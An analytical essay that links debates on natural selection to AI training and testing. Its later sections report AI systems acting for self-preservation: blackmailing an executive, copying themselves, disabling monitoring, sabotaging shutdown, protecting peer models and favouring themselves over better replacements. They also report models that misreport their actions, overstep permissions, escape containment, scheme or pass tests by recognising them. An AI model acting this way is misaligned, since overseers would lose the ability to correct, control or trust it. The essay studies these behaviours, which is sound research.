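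Psillos's comparison with genes assumes that everything that passes a filter shares one underlying cause. But about a fifth of red-haired people lack the usual gene variant for red hair. Similarly, some bacteria resist penicillin by making an enzyme that destroys the drug, while others have an altered form of the protein that penicillin attacks. Adding clavulanic acid often blocks the enzyme but doesn't help against the altered protein, so a doctor who knows only that a strain survived penicillin can't tell which treatment will work.

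Van der Merwe objects that Wray lets scientists' interests and preferences determine which theories survive. If they did, he argues, theories would go in and out of fashion like styles in art. He thinks theories don't do this because scientists insist on claims that they can test against the physical world. Whether or not the comparison with art holds, we can learn something from survival only if we know what the filter was. If a technician keeps the most brightly coloured colonies from a dish, the survivors will be bright, but they may or may not resist a drug.

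### Neander's reply

Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988 and again in 1995, arguing that he had considered only a single round of selection, in which a filter acts on existing variants, as an entry test does on children at a classroom door. In cumulative selection, earlier rounds affect which variants arise later. She concluded that if selection helped to build a complex trait, it also helps to explain why an individual has that trait.

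The defence that needs three changes illustrates her point. Once selection has spread two of them through the population, a new copy needs only the third. A classroom rule has no similar effect on whether the next child can read.

In 1998 Denis Walsh pointed out that "selection explains why a bacterium in this flask has the defence" can mean either that selection explains why the flask contains such a bacterium at all, or that the flask contains a particular bacterium whose defence selection explains. Neander's argument supports the first claim, which Sober does not dispute. Sober has said that his view is not about whether selection is creative.

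The second claim is harder to establish. A new copy whose parent has two of the three changes is equally likely to have all three whether such parents fill the population or its parent is the last one alive. Selection made such parents common without changing what any of them passed on. Neander is right that selection explains how the complete defence came to exist, but that leaves open why this copy has it.

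Even if selection explains why a copy exists, it doesn't follow that selection explains the copy's traits. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, shows that if whatever explained a copy's existence also explained its traits, an appendix that helped someone's ancestors to survive would explain why that person has opposable thumbs. Sober compared the mistake to explaining a choice of dessert by a sweet tooth, which explains why the waiter brings dessert but not why he brings cake instead of ice cream.

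### Could the same individual have had another parent?

Sober's argument depends on what would have happened if selection had been different. Suppose an influenza particle inherited an altered surface from its parent. If people's antibodies had attacked the altered form instead of the old one, the parent might have left no copies, and this particle would never have existed. Any copies the parent did leave would have had the altered surface. Either way, this particle would not have had the old surface.

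In 2001 Joel Pust noted that this reasoning also needs the premise that an individual could not have had different parents, which philosophers call origin essentialism. Without it, someone could say that the same particle might have come from a parent with the old surface. Mohan Matthen had already challenged the premise in 1999. Suppose a female has a calf by one male because selection has removed another. If selection had removed the first male instead, she would have had a calf by the second. Matthen asked why that could not have been the same calf with different genes, and argued that population genetics does not need Sober's assumption about identity.

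After his challenge, only the negative view seemed to need an assumption about identity. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that both sides need one. Anyone who claims that selection explains why this calf has one trait rather than another must describe a situation in which the same calf has the other trait, and say what makes it the same calf.

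Helgeson illustrates this with his own journey to work. He arrived at nine, and if he had walked he would have arrived at half past. The man who walks is still Helgeson, because his life is continuous with that of the man who got out of bed that morning. Now suppose he explains his nine o'clock arrival by the fact that he didn't die in the night. In the alternative history, where he did die, a colleague named Charlotte arrives at half past nine, and he claims that she is him. That explanation is plainly bad. When selection differs over several generations, the organisms at the end share no earlier stage of life with the actual ones, so continuity can't show that any of them is the same individual.

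Witteveen (2019) argues in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* that even if a calf could have had another father, critics must also show that a change in selection would have caused this particular calf to be born to him. Nobody has shown this, and it looks even harder to show for viruses. A virus particle has hardly any history apart from the cell that made it and the genome it received, so if both had been different, it is hard to see what would make it the same particle.

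### The disputed test for an explanation

Birch accepts Sober's premise about parents but rejects the test that Sober's side assumes, on which selection explains why an organism has one trait rather than another only if the opposite selection would have given it the other trait. Birch describes a dark moth whose parents carried a gene for dark colour. Birds ate pale moths so reliably that pale parents would have died before breeding. If the parents had been pale, the moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. By this test, the parents' genes don't help to explain the moth's colour, which is absurd.

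He prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to work out the most plausible way the other outcome could have happened and list what would have had to change. For the moth to be pale, its parents would have needed the pale gene and the birds would have had to spare them. The list includes a change in what the birds ate, so selection is part of the explanation.

Witteveen replies that the question "why is this moth dark rather than pale?" assumes that the moth exists, so we should compare only cases in which it does. In those cases pale parents have a pale moth, so the test gives the right answer about genes. The birds' restraint is needed only for the moth to be born, which the question takes for granted. This reply is convincing for the question as Witteveen frames it.

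Birch, however, has the broader worry that if selection explains no individual's traits, the good fit between a particular chameleon and its surroundings seems to have no explanation. Someone could know everything about how the chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping feet and still be amazed when it hatches, climbs a tree and catches a fly. A defender of the negative view can answer that inheritance explains the tongue and feet, and that selection explains why the animals living in such trees are mostly ones with tongues and feet like these. But people who ask why a chameleon is so well adapted often want the explanation from selection.

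Cheng thinks both questions are legitimate. One asks why an individual with the trait exists, and selection can help to answer it. The other takes the individual as given and asks why it has this trait rather than another. Stegmann also looks for a middle position in *What can natural selection explain?*, arguing that selection can explain one specific kind of fact about individuals and their traits.

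### Defences that come from a neighbour

Cheng argues that the negative view fails in some cases even for the narrower question, and one of these cases is common among microbes. Bacteria often acquire genes from other bacteria through direct contact, sometimes across species. Suppose a bacterium receives a resistance gene that had become common in a neighbouring species because antibiotics favoured it. If selection had eliminated the gene from that species, the bacterium would have lacked it but would still have been the same bacterium, because it existed before the gene arrived.

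Brian McLoone, who defends the negative view, replies to such cases that a bacterium that had not received the gene would be a different individual, and that these cases are rare exceptions. Neither reply is persuasive. Cheng points out that the new gene is a tiny part of the genome, and that nobody calls a virus a parent when it inserts some of its genes into a bacterium. Gene transfer is also common among bacteria and is one of the main ways they become resistant to antibiotics.

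Partnerships between species raise a similar problem. Young Hawaiian squid pick up their glowing bacteria from seawater after hatching. If selection in the sea had favoured a dimmer strain, a given squid might have glowed less. When selection shapes the environment an organism needs to develop a trait, Witteveen classes the explanation as developmental. This preserves the negative view only by relabelling the explanation, because selection still makes a difference to a trait of an organism that would have existed anyway.

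These exceptions concern bacteria and squid, which are vehicles. If the gene is the replicator, the negative view still holds for it. A particular copy of a resistance gene codes for its enzyme because the cell copied it from a gene that did. Different selection might have prevented this copy from being made, but it would not have made the same copy code for something else.

### Predicting an untested virus

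A selection history can support a prediction about an individual's traits even if it does not explain them. In the invented example of the million variants, a virologist who picks one survivor at random can be 83% confident, before testing it, that it is hidden from the immune system. She reasons in the same way as a visitor who expects a child in Sober's classroom to be able to read.

Suppose copying preserves the hidden feature 99.9% of the time, and an exposed variant produces a hidden copy one time in 10,000. A fresh copy from a randomly chosen survivor still has about an 83% chance of being hidden. If the virologist tests the parent, that chance becomes 99.9% if the parent is hidden and 0.01% if it is exposed. The history of selection then no longer changes the estimate, because it was only evidence about the parent.

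Resistance in bacteria is less predictable from the parent, because the daughter of a susceptible cell may acquire a resistance gene from a neighbour within hours. A doctor therefore needs to know which genes are common in the surrounding population as well as whether the parent was resistant.

The forecast also depends on the hazard staying the same, and people's antibodies change from one influenza season to the next. Virologists test whether a new strain will escape by mixing it with antibodies from ferrets infected with earlier strains. They also look for changes at the spots on the surface protein where antibodies bind. These methods work on a strain with no record of survival, and they can show why its defence might fail.

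None of this applies to a new lineage with no ancestors among the survivors. Its chance of being hidden is still 0.01%, the same as for each of the original million.

### What the dispute means for the possibility and tendency claims

The possibility claim holds whether Sober or Neander is right. Sober would attribute an influenza particle's altered surface to a copying error and inheritance, and Neander would add a history of selection, but neither explanation requires anything in the virus to represent a goal.

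The tendency claim is easier to challenge, because the replicators that survive a filter are a poor guide to new ones, just as Sam's classroom is to how well most children read. Neander's argument supports the claim only for descendants of lineages that have already been through many rounds of selection. These descendants start out with most of a defence in place, unlike systems made without such ancestors.

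Anyone defending the tendency claim for a new system therefore has to argue from how that system works, as Omohundro did with his chess robot.

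## Training as a filter on AI systems

Training adjusts a language model's weights for weeks or months before release. If training acts on the model as antibodies act on influenza, persistence traits could build up during that time. Whether they do depends on what varies during training and what training removes or keeps.

### Following a slope

A neural network is a very long formula, and its weights are the numbers in it. Developers start with random weights and choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the network predicts the next word of a text, and the loss is high if it gave the actual next word a low probability. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers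 the loss, then repeats the calculation with more text.

Suppose a network has only one weight, x, and its loss is (x − 3)². The slope is 2(x − 3), which is −6 when x is 0. If each training step subtracts a tenth of the slope from x, then x moves from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and reaches about 2.97 after 20 steps.

Later training stages use the same method with different scores. In fine-tuning on examples, developers supply example answers and the network learns to predict them. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

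Influenza exists as billions of particles, whereas gradient descent usually works on one network and overwrites its old weights with new ones. The slope of the loss determines these changes, so they aren't accidental. The deflationary argument assumed that variants arise without regard to whether they will last, so in its current form it does not apply to gradient descent. Gradient descent is more like Arthur's single lock, whose wheels stop when they reach the right letter.

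The difference between random and calculated changes matters less than it seems. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that never calculates a slope. It nudges every weight by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with spread σ, and measures the change in the loss, ΔU. It keeps the nudge with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)) and otherwise restores the old weights. It therefore always keeps nudges that lower the loss, and β sets how strictly it rejects the others.

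They proved that if the nudges are very small, the weights drift down the slope at a rate of βσ²/2 times its steepness, with random noise on top. Averaged over many runs, this is gradient descent. If the procedure rejects every nudge that raises the loss, the drift still points down the slope but has a fixed length of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With one weight, for example, half the nudges go the right way and are 0.8σ long on average, and the other half are rejected, so the average move is 0.4σ.

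This result requires only a single network. More elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those where many networks exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The random procedure is also very inefficient. In a network with a million weights, a typical nudge is about 1,000σ long, and only about 0.4σ of that is progress.

Training can therefore resemble cumulative selection even though nothing is born or dies, but it selects for low loss rather than persistence. A pattern of weights that handles French verbs lasts through millions of updates because the loss would rise without it. It persists because it is useful, as wheat does, and needs no defence traits.

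### Drawing networks at random

A large network can usually fit its training examples with a huge number of different weight settings, many of which do badly on new examples. Researchers have long suspected that gradient descent favours those that do better. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this by replacing gradient descent with guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly.

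Guess and check filters randomly drawn networks, and no draw builds on an earlier one. Even so, when there were few training examples, the networks it found did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. The experiments had to be small because a random network becomes much less likely to fit every training example as examples are added. *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023 conference slides) includes a run with 16 images of handwritten digits from two classes. If a random network were right about each image half the time, about one draw in 65,000 would fit all 16 images, and about one in 10^30 would fit 100.

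*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the 2023 experiments. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Alexander and colleagues then proved a similar result for a simplified kind of network. As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a random network that ignores the training data. As the network gains layers, guess and check improves until it is perfect.

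*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains how random drawing could work. Suppose a small network can produce the right answers. A large network can imitate it in a vast number of ways, because most of the large network's weights can vary without affecting the result. Large networks that imitate the small one can therefore far outnumber those that fit the data by accident. If the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the error on new examples is at most about 300,000 (10 × 3 × 1,000 × 10) divided by the number of training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. By comparison, the large network has about nine million weights.

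Madhow and Wang's upper limit on the error gets looser as the large network gets wider. This is compatible with Alexander and colleagues' result, because the actual error can be below the limit and the two results are for different types of network. Neither result is about self-protection, but both are relevant to traits that don't affect the training score. Networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data would have such a trait as often as it occurs among all that fit, so no filtering would be needed to explain it.

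### When stopping early costs reward

Survivorship can explain self-protection in AI systems only if variants with the behaviour survive training at a higher rate than variants without it, as the odds formula requires. Most training gives no obvious reason to expect this. In pretraining, the network is scored on each word, and nothing it does can prolong or shorten the process. Predicting what a frightened character will say lowers the loss, but the network isn't protecting itself by doing so. When a model is trained to answer a single question, the attempt ends with the answer, and stopping carries no penalty.

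An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, might work for hours on a program and receive a reward only if the program finally works, so it gets nothing if something stops it halfway. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, points out that persistence through setbacks makes such an agent useful, but in extreme cases becomes resistance to correction. He also reports a suggestion by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may teach models to work around obstacles, including instructions, because it mostly rewards correct final answers.

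Such training can be slow to spread a rare behaviour. Let p be the probability that the model keeps going when something threatens to stop it, and suppose this earns an average reward of R₁, compared with R₀ for giving way. The average reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. If p is a logistic (S-shaped) function of one weight, the slope that gradient descent follows is p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). This slope is tiny when p is close to zero, because the model almost never tries the behaviour and so almost never earns the extra reward.

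A bacterial type that leaves 5% more offspring than its rivals gains on them by 5% per generation however rare it is, so it goes from one in a million to half the population in about 280 generations. With a reward advantage of 0.05 and steps equal to the slope of the expected reward, reinforcement learning would need about 20 million updates to make the same change in how often a model keeps going. If the model already kept going one time in a hundred, about 2,200 updates would be enough to reach half. What the model learned earlier, from human text for instance, can therefore determine whether the behaviour is common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

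This simplified calculation could be wrong in either direction. Real networks use the same weights in many situations, so practice at overcoming ordinary obstacles could raise p even if training included no interruptions. But interruptions may be rare, and if only one attempt in 1,000 includes one, the average advantage is 1,000 times smaller. Developers can also give a higher reward for stopping when asked, and p then decreases according to the same formula.

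Developers can also put the behaviour in on purpose, as people did with Conficker, so it can arise without any competition between variants. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on examples that treat continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the answer to "Are you alive?" denies biological life and then explains what shutdown would lose, such as accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 new scenarios, in which another model talked to them for up to eight turns and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for the model's own continuation, but no refusal or deception.

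### Several motives behind one behaviour

Even if training favours a behaviour, it may not determine the motive behind it. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed this point in 2025 as the behavioural selection model. The model concerns which "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's processing that drive its actions, cause themselves to be selected. A pattern that produces high-scoring behaviour in training is likely to influence the system's behaviour after release.

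The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well in training because they would produce the same behaviour, including exploiting mistakes in the scoring. A fitness-seeker's final goal is to be selected, or something close to that, such as reward. A schemer has some other long-term goal and performs well in training because that leads to power it can use later. A kludge is a collection of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering the user.

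The differences would appear in new situations. A capable schemer might take power away from people once it had a real chance, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue any unfamiliar strategy competently. Schemers and fitness-seekers represent a goal, but a kludge need not. Evidence that training produced self-protective behaviour would therefore not show whether anything in the system wanted to persist.

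If the three kinds score equally well, the odds formula implies that training leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so any difference in how common they are has to come from how readily each arises. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer has to work out that behaving well now serves a distant end, whereas a system that aims directly at reward can skip that step.

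The follow-up post also says that the model omits what may be the main cause of AI motives, a system's own reflection and deliberation. It predicts that motives will change after release too, particularly if AI systems become better at remembering and at communicating with each other, which would make training only one stage in the development of those motives.

### The counting argument

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a more direct argument about how readily schemers arise, though he regarded it as imprecise. A system that behaves well because it wants what its developers want must have fairly specific goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because such a goal gives it a reason to behave well until it has power. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour, so, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

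Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect trained networks to fail on new examples, but they usually do well.

A defender can answer that we should count weight settings, not functions or goals. The work on random networks supports this way of counting, because a simple function can correspond to an enormous number of settings, but it doesn't show which motive is simpler. Suppose each weight can take only two values, and sincere good behaviour requires 20 particular weights to have the right values. Then about one setting in a million (2^20) produces it. If each scheming goal requires 30 such weights, partly because the system also has to work out why behaving well serves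 that goal, then about one setting in a billion (2^30) produces any given scheming goal.

Sincere systems would outnumber schemers by about 100 to one if there were ten possible scheming goals. The two would be about equally common with 1,000 goals, and schemers would lead by nearly 1,000 to one with a million. The result depends on how many goals there are compared with how many extra weights each needs, and nobody has measured either for a real model. Gradient descent also may not find networks in proportion to their number, as Alexander and colleagues' results on width suggest. The counting argument is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely scheming is.

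### Tests in which models acted to keep running

Researchers have also tested existing models for self-protective behaviour. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of 16 models from several developers. Each had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. According to Chin's review of these experiments, several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail the executive. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways to achieve the assigned goal, and they reported no such behaviour in real use.

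In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported tests in which it gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that another model would replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of these tests and to disable monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1%. Apollo said its tests measured what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

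Palisade Research used a simpler design. Models solved a series of mathematics problems and then received a warning that asking for the next one would shut them down. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 79 of 100 runs. An explicit instruction to allow it reduced this to 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. In October 2025 Palisade tried stronger instructions that put compliance above everything else. Resistance fell in most models, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

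These tests measure what a model does under threat, but a model might have good reason to object to a replacement that is no better. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favoured keeping the old system when it was the system in use, but favoured installing the new one when it was the replacement.

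Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. The highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often pointed out the drawbacks of switching when they were the system in use and dismissed them when they were the replacement. The effect was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better. The verdicts models gave as outsiders agreed closely with those they gave as the replacement, but much less with those they gave as the system in use, especially in models with high rates.

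A model that answered at random would favour itself both times in 25% of cases, giving it a self-preservation rate of 25%. It would favour the other system both times just as often, but Migliarini and colleagues found that outcome extremely rare, so random answers can't explain even the lower rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a low rate, but its consistency may partly reflect excessive deference. In a further test with real benchmark scores, it accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including models with lower scores.

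The largest uncertainty is how the assigned roles affect the models' choices. A model told "you are the system in use" may argue for that system as a lawyer argues for a client, even if it has no tendency to protect itself outside the exercise. One model's rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% when an added sentence told it to accept replacement, and to 67.9% when it was told that the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old system. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not motives.

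Some test designs invite role-play more openly. The main prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) calls the situation a simulation and asks the model for "superficial thoughts" to show users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. A model that writes sinister inner thoughts in response may only be continuing the story the prompt started.

### Selection, imitation, instructions or the task

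These results have at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Training may have selected for models that stay in operation, because reinforcement learning rewarded them for it. Models may have learned self-protection by imitating human text. The instructions may have been ambiguous, or the models may just have been pursuing the task they were given.

The imitation explanation has gained support from Anthropic's own work. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* notes that accurately predicting text requires generating realistic dialogue and stories about characters with psychological depth. A model that has learned this can take on a character, and many stories about AI contain machines that refuse to be switched off. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now attributes the blackmail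 mostly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

The remedy fits this account. The Next Web (2026) describes training data in which fictional AI characters face similar dilemmas, choose differently and explain why. Chin reports that training of this kind reduced the blackmail rate in Anthropic's test from 65% to 19%. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But these results don't establish the cause, because new stories could also suppress a behaviour that came from reinforcement learning.

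Chin argues that the same motive may reappear in another form, and cites later results from Anthropic's researchers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) does describe models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These are serious failures, but helping a user commit fraud doesn't make a model harder to remove. They show that fixing one harmful behaviour leaves others in place, but provide little evidence about self-protection.

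A University of California study found models protecting other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may be copying a human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers. Rewarding a model for its own continued operation wouldn't directly explain this, but imitation would.

Natural selection might also shape AI systems indirectly, through their imitation of humans. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that organisms have a drive to maintain themselves because selection eliminated those without one. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks language models have no such drive, because they produce outputs for people and take their goals from prompts. But he also holds that they absorb human values from text, and one's own survival is among the most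 common of these values. A model could then reproduce a pattern of self-protection that selection produced in our ancestors, even if no filter had ever favoured it among AI systems.

The instructions and the task are strong candidates for explaining the resistance to shutdown in Palisade's test. Migliarini and colleagues cite a criticism by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that the resistance may come from conflicting instructions. The model had orders to finish the problems and a warning that continuing would shut it down, and it wasn't clear which mattered more. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs when the wording gave the shutdown order priority over the task. It also complied every time when the shutdown came only after it had finished the task.

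That pattern fits a model trying to complete its work better than one trying to survive. Omohundro's chess robot would behave in much the same way. But some of Palisade's results fit this explanation less well. Clearer instructions did not remove the resistance in every model, and models resisted more when told they would never run again. The problems go unfinished whether or not the shutdown is permanent, so the task alone can't explain the difference. The more dramatic wording may have made the situation resemble a story about a machine facing death.

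On the present evidence, imitation and pursuit of the task explain most of these results, though selection in training could plausibly contribute too in agents that practise long tasks. Two of the models in Migliarini and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, seem to offer a test. They started from the same base model but had different later training, which for the Thinking model included reinforcement learning on reasoning. If that training favoured self-protection, the Thinking model should have the higher rate, but its rate was 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the Instruct model.

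The comparison is flawed, though, because the second model also reasons at length before it answers, which lowers the rate even when the weights are identical. The smaller Qwen3-8B had a rate of 41.6% with reasoning on and 85.6% with it off. The gap between the two larger models might therefore come entirely from the second model's reasoning. Reasoning may also help a model notice that it is being tested.

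A better test would run the same scenarios on checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. Each explanation predicts a different history:

| Explanation | Expected pattern across checkpoints | Change that should reduce the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selection in training | Rare after pretraining, then rising during reinforcement learning on long tasks | Training in which interruptions cost no reward |
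| Imitation of human text | Present after pretraining, or as soon as the model takes on a character | Different stories about AI in the training text |
| Ambiguous instructions | Present wherever the model can follow instructions but has no clear order of priority | Wording that puts shutdown first |
| Pursuit of the assigned task | Rising as the model gets better at planning | Shutting down after the task is finished |

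Comparing checkpoints would need care because a model fresh from pretraining continues a text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to present each scenario as a document to complete. The rate could also rise later just because the model had begun to understand the scenario. Researchers could test more directly whether reward was the cause by training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with rewards that depend on avoiding interruption and one without.

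It would also take many runs. If a model resists in 7 of 100 runs, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a rise from 4% to 7% between checkpoints could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs at each checkpoint, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. Nobody seems to have published such a series for self-protective behaviour, but developers can already test models partway through training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and that the assessment revealed agentic misalignment.

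## Testing, release and use as filters on AI systems

After training, a developer usually has several candidate models, such as different checkpoints, and releases only a few. Customers try the released models and keep using some of them. If a model is open-weights, meaning the developer has published its weights, anyone can copy and alter it. The developer eventually retires the model. Each of these steps filters AI systems, but different people carry them out for different purposes, and most of the steps don't favour models that are hard to remove.

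| Stage | Who sets the criterion | When persistence traits pay |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer's staff and any outside testers | When a fault stays hidden during the test |
| Release | The company's managers, who also watch rivals and regulators | Seldom, unless customers want systems that keep running |
| Use | Customers | When they come to depend on a model and object to losing it |
| Copying of open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | When somebody tries to delete the copies and misses some |
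| Retirement | The developer, largely on cost | When withdrawing a model costs more than keeping it |

### A test and the faults it misses

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, and 50 of them have a fault, such as a habit of misreporting what they have done. A test exposes the fault in 40 of these, and the developer rejects them. The test also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound models, so the developer rejects those 95 too. The remaining 865 models include 10 faulty ones, so the faulty share has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%.

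That is a real improvement, but it also changes what a typical fault looks like. The test could detect the fault in four out of five of the original faulty models, but it cannot detect the fault in any that remain.

Repeating the test may not help, because the ten remaining faulty models may misbehave only in situations that the test doesn't include. A second run would then catch none of them, and if it raised false alarms about another 10% of the sound models, the faulty share would rise slightly, to about 1.3%. If instead each faulty model had an 80% chance of showing its fault on any run, a second run would catch about eight of the ten, and the faulty share would drop to about 0.3%.

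A fault can stay hidden without any deception by the model. For example, a model might go wrong only in conversations longer than those in the test. A more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The developer can't tell from the record of passes and failures which kind of fault got through, because the record would be the same in both cases.

Hidden faults can also accumulate. Suppose the developer builds each new batch of models from the last batch's survivors, and the new models inherit any faults. In every batch, 5% of the sound models acquire a new fault, and the test misses one in five of these. After ten batches, about 12% of the released models have a hidden fault, even if false alarms now affect models with hidden faults as often as sound ones. The share grows mostly because each batch adds new faults and the test removes none of the old ones. A different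 test that caught half of them would roughly halve the share, so developers have good reason to keep changing their tests.

The calculation makes more precise the objection by Müller and his co-authors that developers can test complex systems only by their behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a fault that a developer misses is released in every copy of the model at once, while a farmer who misjudges a bull has only one dangerous animal.

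### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers do reject models that fail. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

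Both traits make a model harder to supervise, and here they prevented its release. Boudry expects this kind of selection from developers, and it works against persistence traits. OpenAI shelved the model despite the commercial pressure to release it, although Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer doing so on safety grounds.

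The decision gives no information about faults that OpenAI's tests would miss. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name them. Outsiders therefore can't judge what else the evaluations would have caught.

Shelving a model doesn't destroy it, so a developer can keep training the same weights until they pass. But the test has then become part of training, and a pass means less. Once people aim at a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure, a problem Heylighen compares to schools teaching to the test.

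### What outsiders see

People outside the companies mostly see released models and reported incidents. In the invented example, they would see 865 models with a fault rate of 1.2%, and the developer's own test would detect none of those faults. Training produced faults at about four times that rate, and most were easy to spot, but outsiders might conclude that faults are rare and usually subtle. They know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI talked about it, but they can't count the candidates that developers dropped without an announcement.

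Incident reports mislead in a different way, because they show that a behaviour occurs but not how often. Free Press Journal lists several incidents from the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and another OpenAI model got into Australia's health system database. If agents overstepped their permissions once in 100,000 tasks and a company ran ten million tasks a week, there would be about 100 cases a week. That would be enough for a steady supply of news, even though agents stayed within their permissions in 99.999% of tasks.

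Reporters also can't cover incidents that nobody has noticed. In September, OpenAI was still reviewing its newer models' past actions and said it might find more incidents, according to Rai. A collection of known incidents therefore contains too many dramatic failures and too few well-concealed ones. This makes it poor evidence of how common self-protective behaviour is, and especially poor evidence that such behaviour is always easy to notice.

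### Competition or breeding

The best-known argument that filtering will produce self-protecting AI systems is in AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies that will erode human control. He adds that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking help information to spread, and that natural selection makes some misalignment inevitable.

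In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich present Hendrycks's case that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because many AI systems exist, they differ in how well they do, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Among animals, cooperation evolves mainly between relatives or where helpers can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold between people and far more capable AI systems.

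Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. Lewontin's conditions for selection hold for dog breeding as well as for wild animals, but the evidence that selection makes animals selfish comes from wild animals. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection is happening, but it greatly affects which traits selection favours, because breeders often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding.

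A population counts as domesticated here if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have been thoroughly domesticated so far. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, whereas under natural selection GPT-4 would have produced it by competing with other models and leaving altered copies of itself.

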